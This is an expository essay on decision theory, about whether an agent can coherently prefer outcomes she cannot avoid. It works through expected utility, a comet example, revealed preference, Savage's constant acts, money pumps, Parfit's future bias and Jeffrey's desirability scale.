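# Preferences over outcomes that cannot be avoided

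## What it means to prefer an outcome and for an outcome to be unavoidable

A person has a preference over an unavoidable outcome when she ranks one way the world could go above another but cannot bring about the one she ranks higher. People seem to have such preferences all the time. For example, they would rather a hurricane turned out to sea, or that a war had never started. In the extreme case, a person may prefer that the world not end but have no means of preventing it. The subject belongs partly to decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, and partly to the philosophy of desire. Many of its puzzles arise because decision theorists developed their tools to analyze choices, and people also desire many things they cannot choose.

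### Preferences, options and outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes preference as a comparative attitude. An agent (usually a person, but possibly anything that can deliberate and act) prefers A to B when she considers A more desirable or choice-worthy than B. The encyclopedia's *Preferences* (2006) contrasts this comparison with calling something good or desired, which evaluates one item alone.

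In everyday speech, someone can prefer one option but choose another because of a promise. Hausman's *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Bonnie, who would prefer to go out with her friends but stays in because she agreed to babysit. Hausman notes that economists would say Bonnie prefers to stay in. They use "preference" to mean a comparison of alternatives in every respect the agent considers relevant, including promises. Decision theorists generally use the word this way too. In this sense, an agent who prefers that the world survive judges survival to be better overall than extinction.

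Preferences rank possible states of the world. When people say that they want tea or a larger flat, they are using shorthand, as Schwarz shows in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Someone who wants tea wants to drink it, and owning a cup of tea locked in a safe would make her no happier. Since preferences rank states of the world, they can rank states that the agent cannot bring about. Hausman's examples include a man who prefers that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico.

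An option is narrower than an object of preference because it must be something the agent can do in the situation at hand. Many decision theorists use the word for anything a preference ranks, which blurs the distinction that matters for unavoidable outcomes. Hausman illustrates the distinction with a shopper, Jill, who prefers bread to a banana but takes the banana because the shop has run out of bread. She still ranks bread higher, but it is no longer one of her options. Richard Jeffrey, whose decision theory treats propositions as the objects of both belief and desire, drew much the same distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that, on his view, the agent ranks her possible acts just as she ranks the weekend's possible weather, and acts differ from weather only in that she has the power to make them true.

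An outcome is a way for things to turn out, described in enough detail to settle everything the agent cares about. Hausman, for example, has no preference between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer" as such, because which he prefers depends on whether it is seven in the morning or a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. If the description of an outcome leaves out something that matters to the agent, the agent's ranking will appear to change when only the circumstances have changed.

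### Probability and expected utility

Agents seldom know which outcome their acts will produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the standard treatment with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The decision is laid out in a table whose rows are her options, whose columns are states (the things outside her control that influence the result), and whose cells are outcomes. Each state has a probability, which most theorists interpret as the agent's degree of belief. Each outcome has a utility, a number that is higher for outcomes she likes better.

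| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 |
| Leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 |

The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability given that option:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here A is the option, o runs over the outcomes, and P_A(o) is the probability of o supposing the agent chooses A. Taking the umbrella scores 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Expected utility theory ranks the options by these scores, so the walker should take the umbrella.

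Every decision table has a column for something the agent cannot control, so such things are ordinary in decision theory. A walker cannot control whether it rains, but she can still stay dry. This report concerns cases in which the agent cannot control the outcome she cares about most.

### Why the zero means nothing

Utilities carry more information than a ranking because they also show how the gaps between outcomes compare, though they carry less than their apparent precision suggests. Suppose the walker's utilities were 4 for being dry and encumbered, 2 for being wet and 8 for being dry and free. The three outcomes keep their order, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home. The decision changes because the relative size of the gaps has changed. In the original table, taking the umbrella made her 5 better off in the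 rain and 5 worse off in the dry. With the new numbers, it makes her 2 better off in the rain and 4 worse off in the dry.

The level from which the numbers start is not. Add a constant c to every utility, and the expected utility of an option becomes

Σ P_A(o) × (U(o) + c) = EU(A) + c × Σ P_A(o) = EU(A) + c

because the probabilities of an option's possible outcomes sum to 1. Every option rises by the same amount and none overtakes another. With 100 added throughout, the original umbrella problem reads 105 against 104, and the advice is unchanged. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number is harmless for a similar reason, since it stretches every gap in proportion. Hausman compares utility in this respect to temperature, which has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary degree in both the centigrade and the Fahrenheit scale.

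The usual way to measure gaps between preferences is with lotteries, a method that Frank Ramsey proposed and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later developed. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok is therefore three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale of preference. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok gets 0.75; if Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok gets 4. Both scales describe the same preferences, but neither shows whether she would find Amsterdam terrible or just less pleasant than the other two, because the method values each city only by comparison with the others.

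So a utility of 0 does not mean that an outcome is neutral, and a negative utility does not by itself mean that an outcome is bad. Some theorists, however, give zero a fixed meaning. Jeffrey's measure of desirability, for instance, usually assigns 0 to the tautology, the proposition true in every possible world. Ordinary expected utility theory does not need this extra convention.

### Four senses of "cannot be avoided"

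People easily confuse several ideas when they talk about what cannot be avoided. Four of these ideas need separate names, because an argument that works for one may fail for another.

An outcome is *unavoidable* when it occurs whichever option the agent takes. Whether an outcome is unavoidable depends on the world and on what the agent can do, and she may be wrong about it. A doctor might have two antibiotics and a patient whose infection resists both. The infection will persist whichever drug she gives, but she does not know this and thinks the newer drug has a fair chance of working. That the infection will persist is unavoidable, but she is not certain of it, and by her own probabilities she even has some control over it.

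An outcome is *certain* when the agent gives it probability 1. Certainty depends on the agent's beliefs, which can be mistaken, so a certain outcome may still be avoidable. A householder who wrongly thinks that his stopcock has seized up may be certain that the kitchen will flood, even though he could easily turn the stopcock and prevent it. He sees no way to avoid the flood, and his probabilities reflect this. If P(O) = 1, the probability that he takes an option A and O does not follow cannot exceed the probability of not-O, which is zero. So P(O given A) = 1 for every option A to which he gives a probability above zero.

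An outcome is *uncontrollable* when none of the agent's options changes its probability. Tomorrow's weather is the standard example. The walker can do nothing about the rain, but she is far from certain that it will rain. An uncontrollable outcome can also be avoidable. Someone choosing between two lottery tickets, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning, cannot change her probability of winning. But if one of them is in fact the winning ticket, whether she wins depends on which she picks.

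An outcome is *settled* when facts outside the agent's control have already fixed it, whether or not she knows them. Past events are the clearest examples. An applicant whose rejection letter is in the post may still think she has an even chance, so her rejection is settled but she isn't certain of it. A settled outcome is always unavoidable, since nothing the agent does now can undo it. But if part of the future is open, an unavoidable outcome need not be settled. For example, a radioactive atom may decay tomorrow whatever anyone does, even though nothing today determines that it will.

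Settled outcomes also show that the phrase "changes the probability" is ambiguous. Robert Nozick illustrated this in 1969 with Newcomb's problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry on rational choice. A predictor who is right 90% of the time offers an agent a closed box and an open one containing $1,000. She may take both boxes or only the closed one. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor has already made the prediction when she chooses, so the contents are settled.

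If the agent starts out thinking either prediction equally likely, the probability of finding the million is 0.9 given that she takes one box and 0.1 given that she takes both. Evidential decision theory uses these conditional probabilities. If utility simply follows money, one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and both together are worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. Causal decision theory instead holds the probability of the contents fixed across her options, because her choice cannot affect what is already in the box, so taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more. On the causal reading, the contents are uncontrollable. On the evidential reading, her choice does change the probability of the contents, though it cannot change the contents themselves. The two readings agree whenever the agent's options carry no information about the states, as in most ordinary cases, including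 the one that follows.

### The comet

Astronomers have found a comet that may hit the Earth some years from now. Either it strikes and ends the world (E), or it misses and the world survives (S). The agent may spend the coming years well (W) or badly (B). She cares only about these two things, so there are four outcomes, and she assigns them the following utilities.

| | Years spent well (W) | Years spent badly (B) |
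|---|---|---|
| World survives (S) | 100 | 80 |
| World ends (E) | 20 | 0 |

Survival adds 80 whether the years go well or badly, and good years add 20 whether or not the world ends. That these amounts stay constant is an assumption about the agent. Schwarz gives a similar table for someone who cares about being free from pain and being admired, in which pain lowers the value by 4 units if she is admired and by 5 if she is not. Her two concerns interact, unlike the comet agent's. Decision theorists call the absence of such interaction separability, and whether a ranking of options can ignore what the options have in common depends on it.

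The lottery method defines what the numbers mean. The agent is indifferent between survival with bad years and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst. She is also indifferent between good years before the end and a gamble with a 20% chance of the best outcome and an 80% chance of the worst. Subtracting 100 from every cell would give 0, −20, −80 and −100 and describe exactly the same preferences, so the 0 in the last cell does not mean that she is unconcerned about a wasted life followed by extinction.

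The impact can be inevitable in any of the four senses. If the comet's orbit already makes a collision inevitable before anyone has seen the comet, E is settled, and therefore unavoidable, even though the agent has no opinion about it. If early observations lead her to give E a probability of one half, and no rocket could change that probability, E is uncontrollable and uncertain. If she has some hope for a rocket that would in fact miss, E is unavoidable, though she believes that launching would lower its probability. Better measurements may eventually raise her probability for E to 1, which changes her beliefs but not the orbit.

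It need not alter the four utilities either, at least as far as the formal theory goes. Schwarz points out that when outcomes are described this fully, any assignment of utilities to them is compatible with any degrees of belief. But this kind of consistency is a weak standard, and it leaves open the main questions about the agent's preference. Is it coherent for her to prefer S to E at all when E is unavoidable? If so, what does that preference imply for the choices she still has, such as how to spend the years before the comet arrives? And once the end of the world is settled, or she has become certain of it, should she still prefer that it not happen?

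## Whether there can be a preference where there is no choice

The comet agent says that she prefers the world to survive, although she can do nothing about the comet. A sceptic can reply that she has no such preference:

1. To prefer A to B is to be disposed to choose A over B.
2. Nobody can choose between an unavoidable outcome and its absence.
3. So nobody can prefer the absence of an unavoidable outcome to its occurrence.

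The first premise has a long history in economics. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists could study consumers through their purchases, without assuming anything about their minds, and many economists in the "revealed preference" tradition that followed treat preference and choice as the same thing. The view is attractive partly because anyone can watch what a shopper buys, whereas people's true motives, as Schwarz remarks in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, are often not what they believe or say they are. If the comet agent would act the same way while hoping for the impact, an economist of this school would say that the word "prefers" describes nothing about her.

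What a person is disposed to choose depends on what she thinks she can do, so her choices can show a preference about an outcome that is in fact unavoidable. For example, someone may launch a rocket to save her life, believing it will work, when it will in fact miss. The launch is as good evidence that she prefers to survive as buying bread is that someone likes bread. The second premise looks true by definition, since an unavoidable outcome occurs whichever option the agent takes, but the argument applies at most to outcomes that the agent believes she cannot affect.

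### Wishes and rankings

Aristotle distinguished choice from wish, which the sceptic treats as the same attitude. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book III, chapter 2), he holds that choice concerns what is in our power, and that anyone who claimed to choose something impossible would seem foolish. But people can wish for impossible things, such as immortality, and for things they can't bring about, such as a particular actor or athlete winning a competition. He adds that wish is mainly for ends and choice for means, so a person wishes to be healthy and chooses the things that will make her healthy.

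A sceptic could accept all of this and say that the comet agent has a wish but no preference. Whether that is more than a point about words depends on whether wishes can be compared and combined in the way preferences can. Jeffrey's theory treats them as if they can. In Jeffrey's *Decision*, a chapter that restates the theory of his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*, he remarks that you can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one even though you know you cannot affect the weather. He defines the desirability of a proposition A as

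des A = E(u | A)

which is the utility the agent expects on the supposition that A is true. She prefers A to B when des A is greater than des B. The formula works the same way for "I take the umbrella" as for "It rains tomorrow", and nothing in the calculation depends on whether she can make either of them true.

Ordinary decisions also require preferences among outcomes that we cannot directly choose. The walker with the umbrella would most like to stay dry without carrying it, but she cannot choose that outcome. She can only leave the umbrella at home, and whether she stays dry then depends on the weather. If she had no preferences among such outcomes, she would have no utilities to average and could not use expected utility theory to decide. So anyone who reads the first premise strictly must reject most of decision theory as well as preferences about the comet.

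The strict reading also gets the order of explanation wrong. Suppose engineers tell the comet agent tomorrow that they have a rocket and that she may decide whether to launch it. She launches it because she already preferred survival. On the strict reading, she began to prefer survival only when she heard the news, and she would stop preferring it if the rocket exploded on the launch pad.

### Hypothetical choices and constant acts

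A better version of the first premise would tie preference to a disposition to choose. A disposition can exist without ever being triggered, just as a glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The comet agent may be disposed to choose survival even if nobody will ever offer it to her. The sceptic's argument then fails, because the second premise is only that she has no opportunity to choose.

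Leonard Savage's theory of choice, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), relies heavily on hypothetical choices. Savage treated an act as a function that assigns a consequence to every state of the world, and he assumed that the agent can rank a very large set of acts, including many she could never perform. He defined preferences between consequences using constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. The agent prefers one consequence to another if she prefers the constant act that yields the first to the one that yields the second.

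Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, show that Savage needs a constant act for every consequence, an assumption he did not include among his postulates, and that his own examples cause trouble for it. In one, a man has to finish an omelet his wife began. There are five good eggs in the bowl, and he has a sixth that may be rotten. Since a good six-egg omelet is a possible consequence, some constant act must give him one even if the sixth egg is rotten. In another, a woman going on a picnic can buy a bathing suit or a tennis racquet but not both. A constant act would have to give her a refreshing swim with her friends even while she sits on the beach with her racquet.

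The comet example poses a worse problem for constant acts. A constant act has the same outcome in every state, so the one for "the world survives" must yield survival even in the state where the comet hits. That is contradictory if the state includes the end of the world, and would require a miracle if it includes only the collision.

Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Leonard Savage, published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. He imagined a man whose beloved wife needs a dangerous operation. The man might rather bet $100 on her survival than on a fair coin, even if he thinks her chances are even, because the money would mean little to him without her. In his reply later that month, Savage agreed that the difficulty was serious, but he was willing to consider an act under which the wife dies and her husband nevertheless has her back in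 good health.

*Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli 2021) gives the algebra behind Aumann's example. The same product of probability and utility can come from different factors, so two people with different beliefs and values can make all the same bets. A husband who thinks his wife has a two-thirds chance of surviving and values money equally whether or not she lives will bet exactly like a husband who thinks she has an even chance and values money half as much if she dies.

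A similar ambiguity hides the comet agent's preference. Compare her with a misanthrope who would like the world to end.

| | Survives, good years | Survives, bad years | Ends, good years | Ends, bad years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet agent | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Misanthrope | 100 | 80 | 220 | 200 |

Let both give the impact a probability of p, which neither can change. For the comet agent, spending the years well rather than badly is worth

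[(1 − p) × 100 + p × 20] − [(1 − p) × 80 + p × 0] = 20

and for the misanthrope it is worth

[(1 − p) × 100 + p × 220] − [(1 − p) × 80 + p × 200] = 20.

The misanthrope's utilities are 200 higher than hers in every outcome where the world ends. Since the options do not affect the probability p of the impact, this adds 200p to each of them and changes no comparison. If both maximize expected utility, they will make the same choices as long as they cannot affect the comet, though one dreads the impact and the other looks forward to it. Choices are no more informative if the agent gives survival a probability of zero, since, as Baccelli notes, they then place no constraint on the utility of survival.

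The two would choose differently if someone offered them a rocket to deflect the comet. Hypothetical choices can therefore reveal a difference that their actual choices do not, but only if they imagine having control over the comet. *State-Dependent Utilities*, a paper on the same problem in Savage's theory, formalizes this approach with a way to find a unique utility for each prize in each state without assuming that any prize has the same value in every state. The method uses a new kind of hypothetical act in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state of nature. In the comet case, the agent would have to rank experiments that determine whether the comet hits.

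Gaifman and Liu propose a repair that needs only two constant acts, one better than the other, for problems with finitely many events, acts and consequences. If the agent ranks an act f between the two, they look for an event E such that she is indifferent between f and a gamble that yields the better constant if E occurs and the worse one otherwise. The utility of f is the probability of E. This removes the need for the miraculous omelet, but it does not show how the comet agent values survival. If good years and bad years serve as the two constants, the method measures only the 20 points between them and not the 80 points between survival and the end of the world.

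Imagining that someone controls an outcome also changes what they are comparing. A doctor may hope that a patient in terrible pain will die in the night and yet refuse to kill him. Her refusal reflects what she thinks of killing as well as what she thinks of his death. If we add her part in the death to the description of the outcome, the hypothetical choice is no longer about the outcome she hoped for. Her case suggests that hypothetical choices don't define preference well, though they are often good evidence of what someone prefers.

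### Preferences that nobody could act on

John Broome went further and argued that decision theory needs preferences that nobody could act on, whatever powers they had. His argument is part of a dispute about how much rationality can demand. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome 1993), a Humean is someone who believes that no preference is irrational on its own. On this view, someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on one finger need not be irrational. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

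Broome's problem case is a man called Maurice. Given the choice, Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. His preferences seem circular. Maurice answers that they are not, because staying at home is cowardly when he could go mountaineering but not when he could visit Rome. He says these are two different outcomes, which he ranks differently.

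If Maurice can escape in this way, so can anyone. Describe each outcome by what he does and what he turned down to do it. His three choices then involve six outcomes:

- home with Rome turned down, over Rome with home turned down;
- Rome with the mountains turned down, over the mountains with Rome turned down;
- the mountains with home turned down, over home with the mountains turned down.

No outcome appears twice, so there is no chain of preferences for transitivity to constrain. Maurice's preferences form a circle again only if he has to be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home, and likewise for Rome and the mountains. But he can never choose between the two ways of staying at home, because which one he gets depends on what else was on offer. Broome calls preferences between outcomes like these non-practical. His argument needs them because practical preferences, the ones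 that could guide a choice, constrain one another only through non-practical ones. He then argues that a Humean cannot require Maurice to be indifferent, because that would rule out a particular preference, and Humeans say rationality never does that. So the moderate Humean ends up allowing any pattern of practical preferences.

James Dreier's reply in *Rational preference* (1996) keeps the non-practical preferences but drops Broome's requirement. Dreier would ask Maurice whether he really cares that staying at home would mean turning down the mountains. If he does, he has a preference between the two ways of staying at home, and his preferences are not circular. If he had not noticed the pattern, or had noticed it but did not care about the difference, he is indifferent between them, and his preferences are irrational by his own standards. This seems a better answer than Broome's requirement,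 because it uses only attitudes that Maurice has. It can take some work to apply, though. Another traveller with the same pattern of choices might be troubled by Rome instead, because being there when she could have been at home makes her homesick, and asking her about cowardice would not reveal this.

Broome and Dreier disagree about what rationality requires of non-practical preferences, but both accept that people have them. These preferences are further removed from choice than the comet agent's, because nobody could choose between Maurice's two ways of staying at home, while someone with a good enough rocket could choose between an impact and a miss. Anyone who accepts that Maurice has a preference between the two ways has no good reason to deny that the comet agent has a preference too.

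The sceptic can still define "preference" as a disposition to choose. Dreier points out that the word has no agreed meaning in decision theory and that the right interpretation depends on what the theory is for. An economist predicting purchases may have no use for preferences that never affect a purchase. That is a reason to omit them from the economist's model, but it does not settle whether people have them.

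### Coherence without trades

It is harder to say what makes such preferences coherent, because one of the best-known arguments for coherence relies on trades. *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* (Dougherty 2011) illustrates it with Jones, who prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry, strawberry to vanilla, and vanilla to chocolate. A trader lets her swap her pint of vanilla, plus a little money, for strawberry, then the strawberry for chocolate, and then the chocolate for the original vanilla. Jones likes every trade, but she ends up with the ice cream she started with and less money. Philosophers call someone in her position a money pump.

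Suppose that someone prefers sun to cloud tomorrow, cloud to rain, and rain to sun. Her preferences are as circular as Jones's, but nobody can sell her the weather, so they cost her nothing. If incoherence were just being open to exploitation, it would be hard to fault her.

Philosophers disagree about what a money pump proves, even where trades are possible. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that the usual argument fails if an agent's choices are judged by her own preferences over outcomes. On her account, the best case against circular preferences treats preferences as dispositions to choose, and it works only for agents who want those dispositions to be stable over time and across different choices. That case gives no obvious reason for anyone to remove circular preferences about outcomes she can't choose, such as the weather.

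In *Decision*, Jeffrey says that a judgment is consistent if some assignment of probabilities and utilities makes it true, a test that does not depend on trades. The circular weather preferences fail it because no three numbers can each be greater than the next with the last greater than the first. Less obviously, the test also requires "A or B" to rank somewhere between A and B when the two cannot both be true. Someone who prefers sun to cloud but would be happier to learn "it will be sunny or cloudy" than to learn "it will be sunny" has made a mistake, even though she has nothing to choose.

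The same test can clear a ranking that looks inconsistent. Jeffrey's example is a person who prefers death to dishonour and means to kill herself if she is dishonoured. It might seem that she must then prefer avoiding dishonour to avoiding death, but she need not. She gives a probability of 0.33 to each of three cases, with utilities in brackets: dishonoured and dead (0), dead without dishonour (1), and alive without dishonour (10). She gives the remaining 0.01 to being dishonoured and alive (−100). The desirability of death is 0.5 and that of dishonour is −2.9, so she does prefer death. But the desirability of avoiding dishonour is 5.5, while that of staying alive is

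(0.33 × 10 − 0.01 × 100) / 0.34 ≈ 6.8.

Staying alive scores higher because, given her plans, it would be a strong sign that she had not been dishonoured.

This standard is weak. The misanthrope's preferences meet it as easily as the comet agent's, and it cannot show that either of them is right about the end of the world. It does answer the charge of incoherence, because one can assign survival a higher number than extinction even when no option would bring survival about.

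### Pain that may already be over

Preferences about the past can lead people to make bad trades, even though nobody can change the past. Derek Parfit described such a preference in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In a version of his case that Dougherty uses, a patient will have either a painful four-hour operation on Tuesday or a painful two-hour operation on Thursday. Each causes several days' amnesia. She wakes on Wednesday, sees the date, and cannot remember whether she has had an operation. Parfit thought that most people in her position would prefer to have had the longer operation already, and that this is not irrational. Philosophers call this preference a bias toward the future, because other things being equal, people want their pains to be in the past and their pleasures in the future.

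On Wednesday the patient cannot affect whether she had an operation on Tuesday, so one might doubt that she can really have a preference about it. Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, answers this doubt with a similar case. A patient wakes with amnesia, and a nurse tells her that the hospital has mixed up its records. Because she does not yet know which records are hers, she can hope that one operation rather than the other is hers. He thinks such cases show that people do have preferences about the past.

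His earlier paper argues that these preferences can do harm when the patient is also averse to risk, meaning that she is always willing to give up at least a little of the average result to narrow the gap between the good and bad possibilities. The paper changes the operations so that the early course is now four hours on Tuesday and one on Thursday, and the late course is three hours on Thursday. The patient thinks the two equally likely. For simplicity, suppose she gives no weight to past pain.

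On Monday a doctor offers her a pill called Help Early. It shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the early course and lengthens it by 31 if she is on the late one. This adds a minute to the pain she expects on average, but it cuts the gap between the two possibilities from two hours to one, and she thinks that is worth the extra minute. On Wednesday the doctor offers her Help Late, which lengthens Thursday's pain by 30 minutes on the early course and shortens it by 30 on the late one. By now she hopes she is on the early course, because most of its pain would be over. Help Late narrows the gap again, this time without raising the average, so she takes it.

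| Pain still to come | Early course | Late course |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, no pill | 5 h | 3 h |
| Monday, with Help Early | 4 h 31 min | 3 h 31 min |
| Wednesday, after Help Early | 31 min | 3 h 31 min |
| Wednesday, after both pills | 1 h 1 min | 3 h 1 min |

Without the pills, she would have had either one or three hours of pain on Thursday. With both, she has an extra minute of pain in either case and gets nothing in return. Knowing the whole plan in advance does not help, because on each day she prefers to take that day's pill whether or not she takes the other. If she has already taken Help Early, refusing Help Late on Wednesday will not restore her original prospects.

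Dougherty considers several replies. One is that the patient would escape if she could bind herself on Monday to refuse Wednesday's pill. But Jones could escape her trader in the same way, so this reply would also weaken the ordinary money pump. Another is that it may be fine for preferences to change over time, as when a liberal youth becomes a conservative in middle age. Dougherty answers that someone whose politics change no longer endorses the old views, whereas the patient thinks both that she was right on Monday and that she is right on Wednesday. He tentatively concludes that the bias toward the future is irrational. The later paper, *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, argues for the same conclusion without the pills. It argues that the rate at which people trade pain or pleasure against other goods should not depend on whether the experience is past or future.

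The pills alone do not establish this. *Can we turn people into pain pumps?* (2023) accepts that it is irrational to combine future bias with strong risk aversion but denies that either must therefore be irrational on its own. Jones's preferences are a good comparison, since any two would be harmless without the third. The paper adds that if either future bias or risk aversion is irrational on its own, there is no reason to think it is future bias, given the evidence about people's actual preferences. Dougherty had considered blaming the combination but found this ad hoc, because he could not see what was special about these two attitudes together. His complaint is fair, but it gives no reason to blame future bias rather than risk aversion.

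The scheme works because the patient's preferences change between Monday and Wednesday. The comet agent's preference for survival need not change, so the pill case gives her no reason to abandon it.

Her preference may still be able to show in her choices. Suppose that she and the misanthrope give the impact a probability of one half, and each must accept one of two bets that pay out as soon as the astronomers are sure of the orbit. The first pays for good years if the comet is going to hit and leaves the bettor with bad years if it is going to miss. The second does the reverse. For the comet agent, the first bet leads to 20 or 80 and the second to 0 or 100. Both average 50, but if she dislikes risk even when she measures outcomes in utility, as Lara Buchak's theory allows, she will take the first. For the misanthrope, the first bet leads to 220 or 80 and the second to 200 or 100. Both average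 150, and with the same dislike of risk he will take the second. Their choices now differ, though neither can do anything about the comet. If both become certain that it will hit, the difference disappears, because each will take the first bet to get the good years.

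## Why a certain outcome scores zero in Jeffrey's decision theory

Once the comet agent is certain of the impact, her preference for survival no longer shows in her bets. It also seems to disappear from the numbers in Jeffrey's decision theory, which assigns the end of the world a desirability of zero, the same as "either it will rain tomorrow or it won't". The score is zero because of where Jeffrey puts the zero of his scale. It doesn't mean that someone who knows the world is about to end has no reason to mind.

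### Jeffrey's averaging rule

How much an agent wants something often depends on how she thinks it would come about. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a picnic that may take place in Alder Park, Buckeye Park or Cedar Park. Suppose the agent gives Alder Park a desirability of 10 and Buckeye Park a desirability of 4, and thinks Alder Park three times as likely as Buckeye Park. If she hears only that the picnic will be in one of these two parks, how pleased should she be? Jeffrey's rule averages the two scores, weighting each by its probability given what she has heard:

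des(A or B) = des(A) × P(A | A or B) + des(B) × P(B | A or B)

The rule applies when A and B cannot both be true and "A or B" has a probability above zero. Here it gives 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5.

The weights are conditional probabilities because an unlikely outcome can still be very desirable. If the agent is almost sure that the picnic will be in Cedar Park, she might give Alder Park a probability of only 0.03 and Buckeye Park 0.01. With these unconditional probabilities as weights, "Alder Park or Buckeye Park" would score 0.34, as if she hardly cared about it, just because she did not expect it.

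We can apply the rule repeatedly until we reach possible worlds, which are complete ways for things to be. The result is

des(A) = Σ u(w) × P(w | A)

where w runs over the worlds and u(w) is the utility of each. This is the conditional expectation E(u | A) from *Decision*, written out as a sum.

The tautology T is true in every world, so its desirability, des(T), is the average utility of all worlds, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. Jeffrey sets des(T) to zero by convention, which means subtracting that average from the utility of every world. A proposition then has a positive score if it is better than what the agent expects overall and a negative score if it is worse. Like any other shift of the zero point, this doesn't change how propositions compare at a given time.

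### Why certainty means zero

Suppose the agent gives B a probability of 1. Supposing that B is true then changes none of her probabilities, so P(w | B) = P(w) = P(w | T) for every world w. It follows that

des(B) = Σ u(w) × P(w | B) = Σ u(w) × P(w | T) = des(T) = 0.

Only the last step uses the convention. If the tautology scored 50, every proposition she was certain of would score 50 too. So the proof shows that all certain outcomes have the same score at any given time, whether they are about the end of the world or the boiling point of water, but it does not show that they have no value.

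The score does not jump to zero at the moment of certainty. For any proposition B with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the averaging rule and the convention together give

des(B) × P(B) + des(not-B) × P(not-B) = 0.

If B is good news, its negation must be bad news, and the more probable of the two has the score closer to zero.

In the comet example, suppose that good and bad years are equally likely and independent of whether the comet hits. On the original scale, the end of the world (E) is then worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10, and survival (S) is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 = 90. If the probability of the impact is p, the agent's overall prospects are worth

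10p + 90(1 − p) = 90 − 80p.

Subtracting this from 10 and from 90 gives her desirabilities on Jeffrey's scale:

des(E) = −80(1 − p)

des(S) = 80p

| Probability of impact | Overall prospects, original scale | des(E) | des(S) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | −40 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 18 | −8 | 72 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 10.8 | −0.8 | 79.2 | 80 |

As the impact becomes more likely, its score, des(E), rises towards zero, but the score for survival stays 80 points higher. When the impact is certain (p = 1), des(E) is exactly zero. Jeffrey's formula then gives no score for survival (S), because it would have to average over worlds to which the agent assigns zero probability.

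A score near zero is therefore a poor guide to how much someone minds an outcome. An agent with a score of −8 for the end of the world might be the comet agent at p = 0.9, or she might be someone who thinks the impact as likely as not and puts survival only 16 points above extinction. The score for survival distinguishes them, since it is 72 for the comet agent and 8 for the other. Anyone who knows both scores can even work out what each agent believes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* derives a formula for this, which here comes to

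p = des(S) / (des(S) − des(E)),

or 72/80 = 0.9 for the comet agent and 8/16 = 0.5 for the other. The gap between the scores reflects how much an agent cares, and the position of zero within the gap reflects what she expects.

The same shift can turn bad news into good news. "The world ends, but the years before it are good" is worth 20 on the original scale. At p = 0.5, this is 30 points below the agent's overall prospects, so it is bad news. At p = 0.9, it is 2 points above them, so it is good news. She still dislikes the end of the world as much as before, but she already expected it, and the good years are more than she expected.

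### News and prices

The usual interpretation is that these scores measure "news value", or how much the agent would welcome learning that a proposition is true. *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) reports that Leonard Savage suggested this interpretation to Jeffrey. A score of zero suits a tautology, or anything else the agent is already sure of, because learning it would not be news. Bradley and Stefánsson give the example of someone who is almost certain to survive the day. She would not be very excited to learn that she will, but she would be devastated to learn that she won't.

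This interpretation needs some care when applied to the end of the world. Nobody could receive the news that the world had already ended, because hearing any news would prove it false. The score therefore has to measure the agent's attitude to the proposition itself, excluding anything she would learn from being told it.

Economists often measure desire by what a person would give up to make something true, and a certain outcome also scores zero on this measure. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that someone who would pay for an outcome while unsure of it would pay less, or nothing, once she knew it would happen anyway. The comet numbers fit this exactly if we measure prices in units of utility. At p = 0.5, the agent's prospects are worth 50 and survival is worth 90, so a guarantee of survival would be worth 40 to her, which is des(S). At p = 0.9, it would be worth 72, because the guarantee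 would remove more danger.

The negative scores also measure the compensation she would need before she let someone make the impact certain. At p = 0.5, she would want 40 units. At p = 0.99, she would accept 0.8, much less than the 20 units that separate good years from bad ones, because she would be giving up only a one per cent chance of avoiding the impact. Both interpretations treat desirability as the difference that a proposition would make, given what the agent already expects. A proposition she is already certain of would make no difference, so it scores zero.

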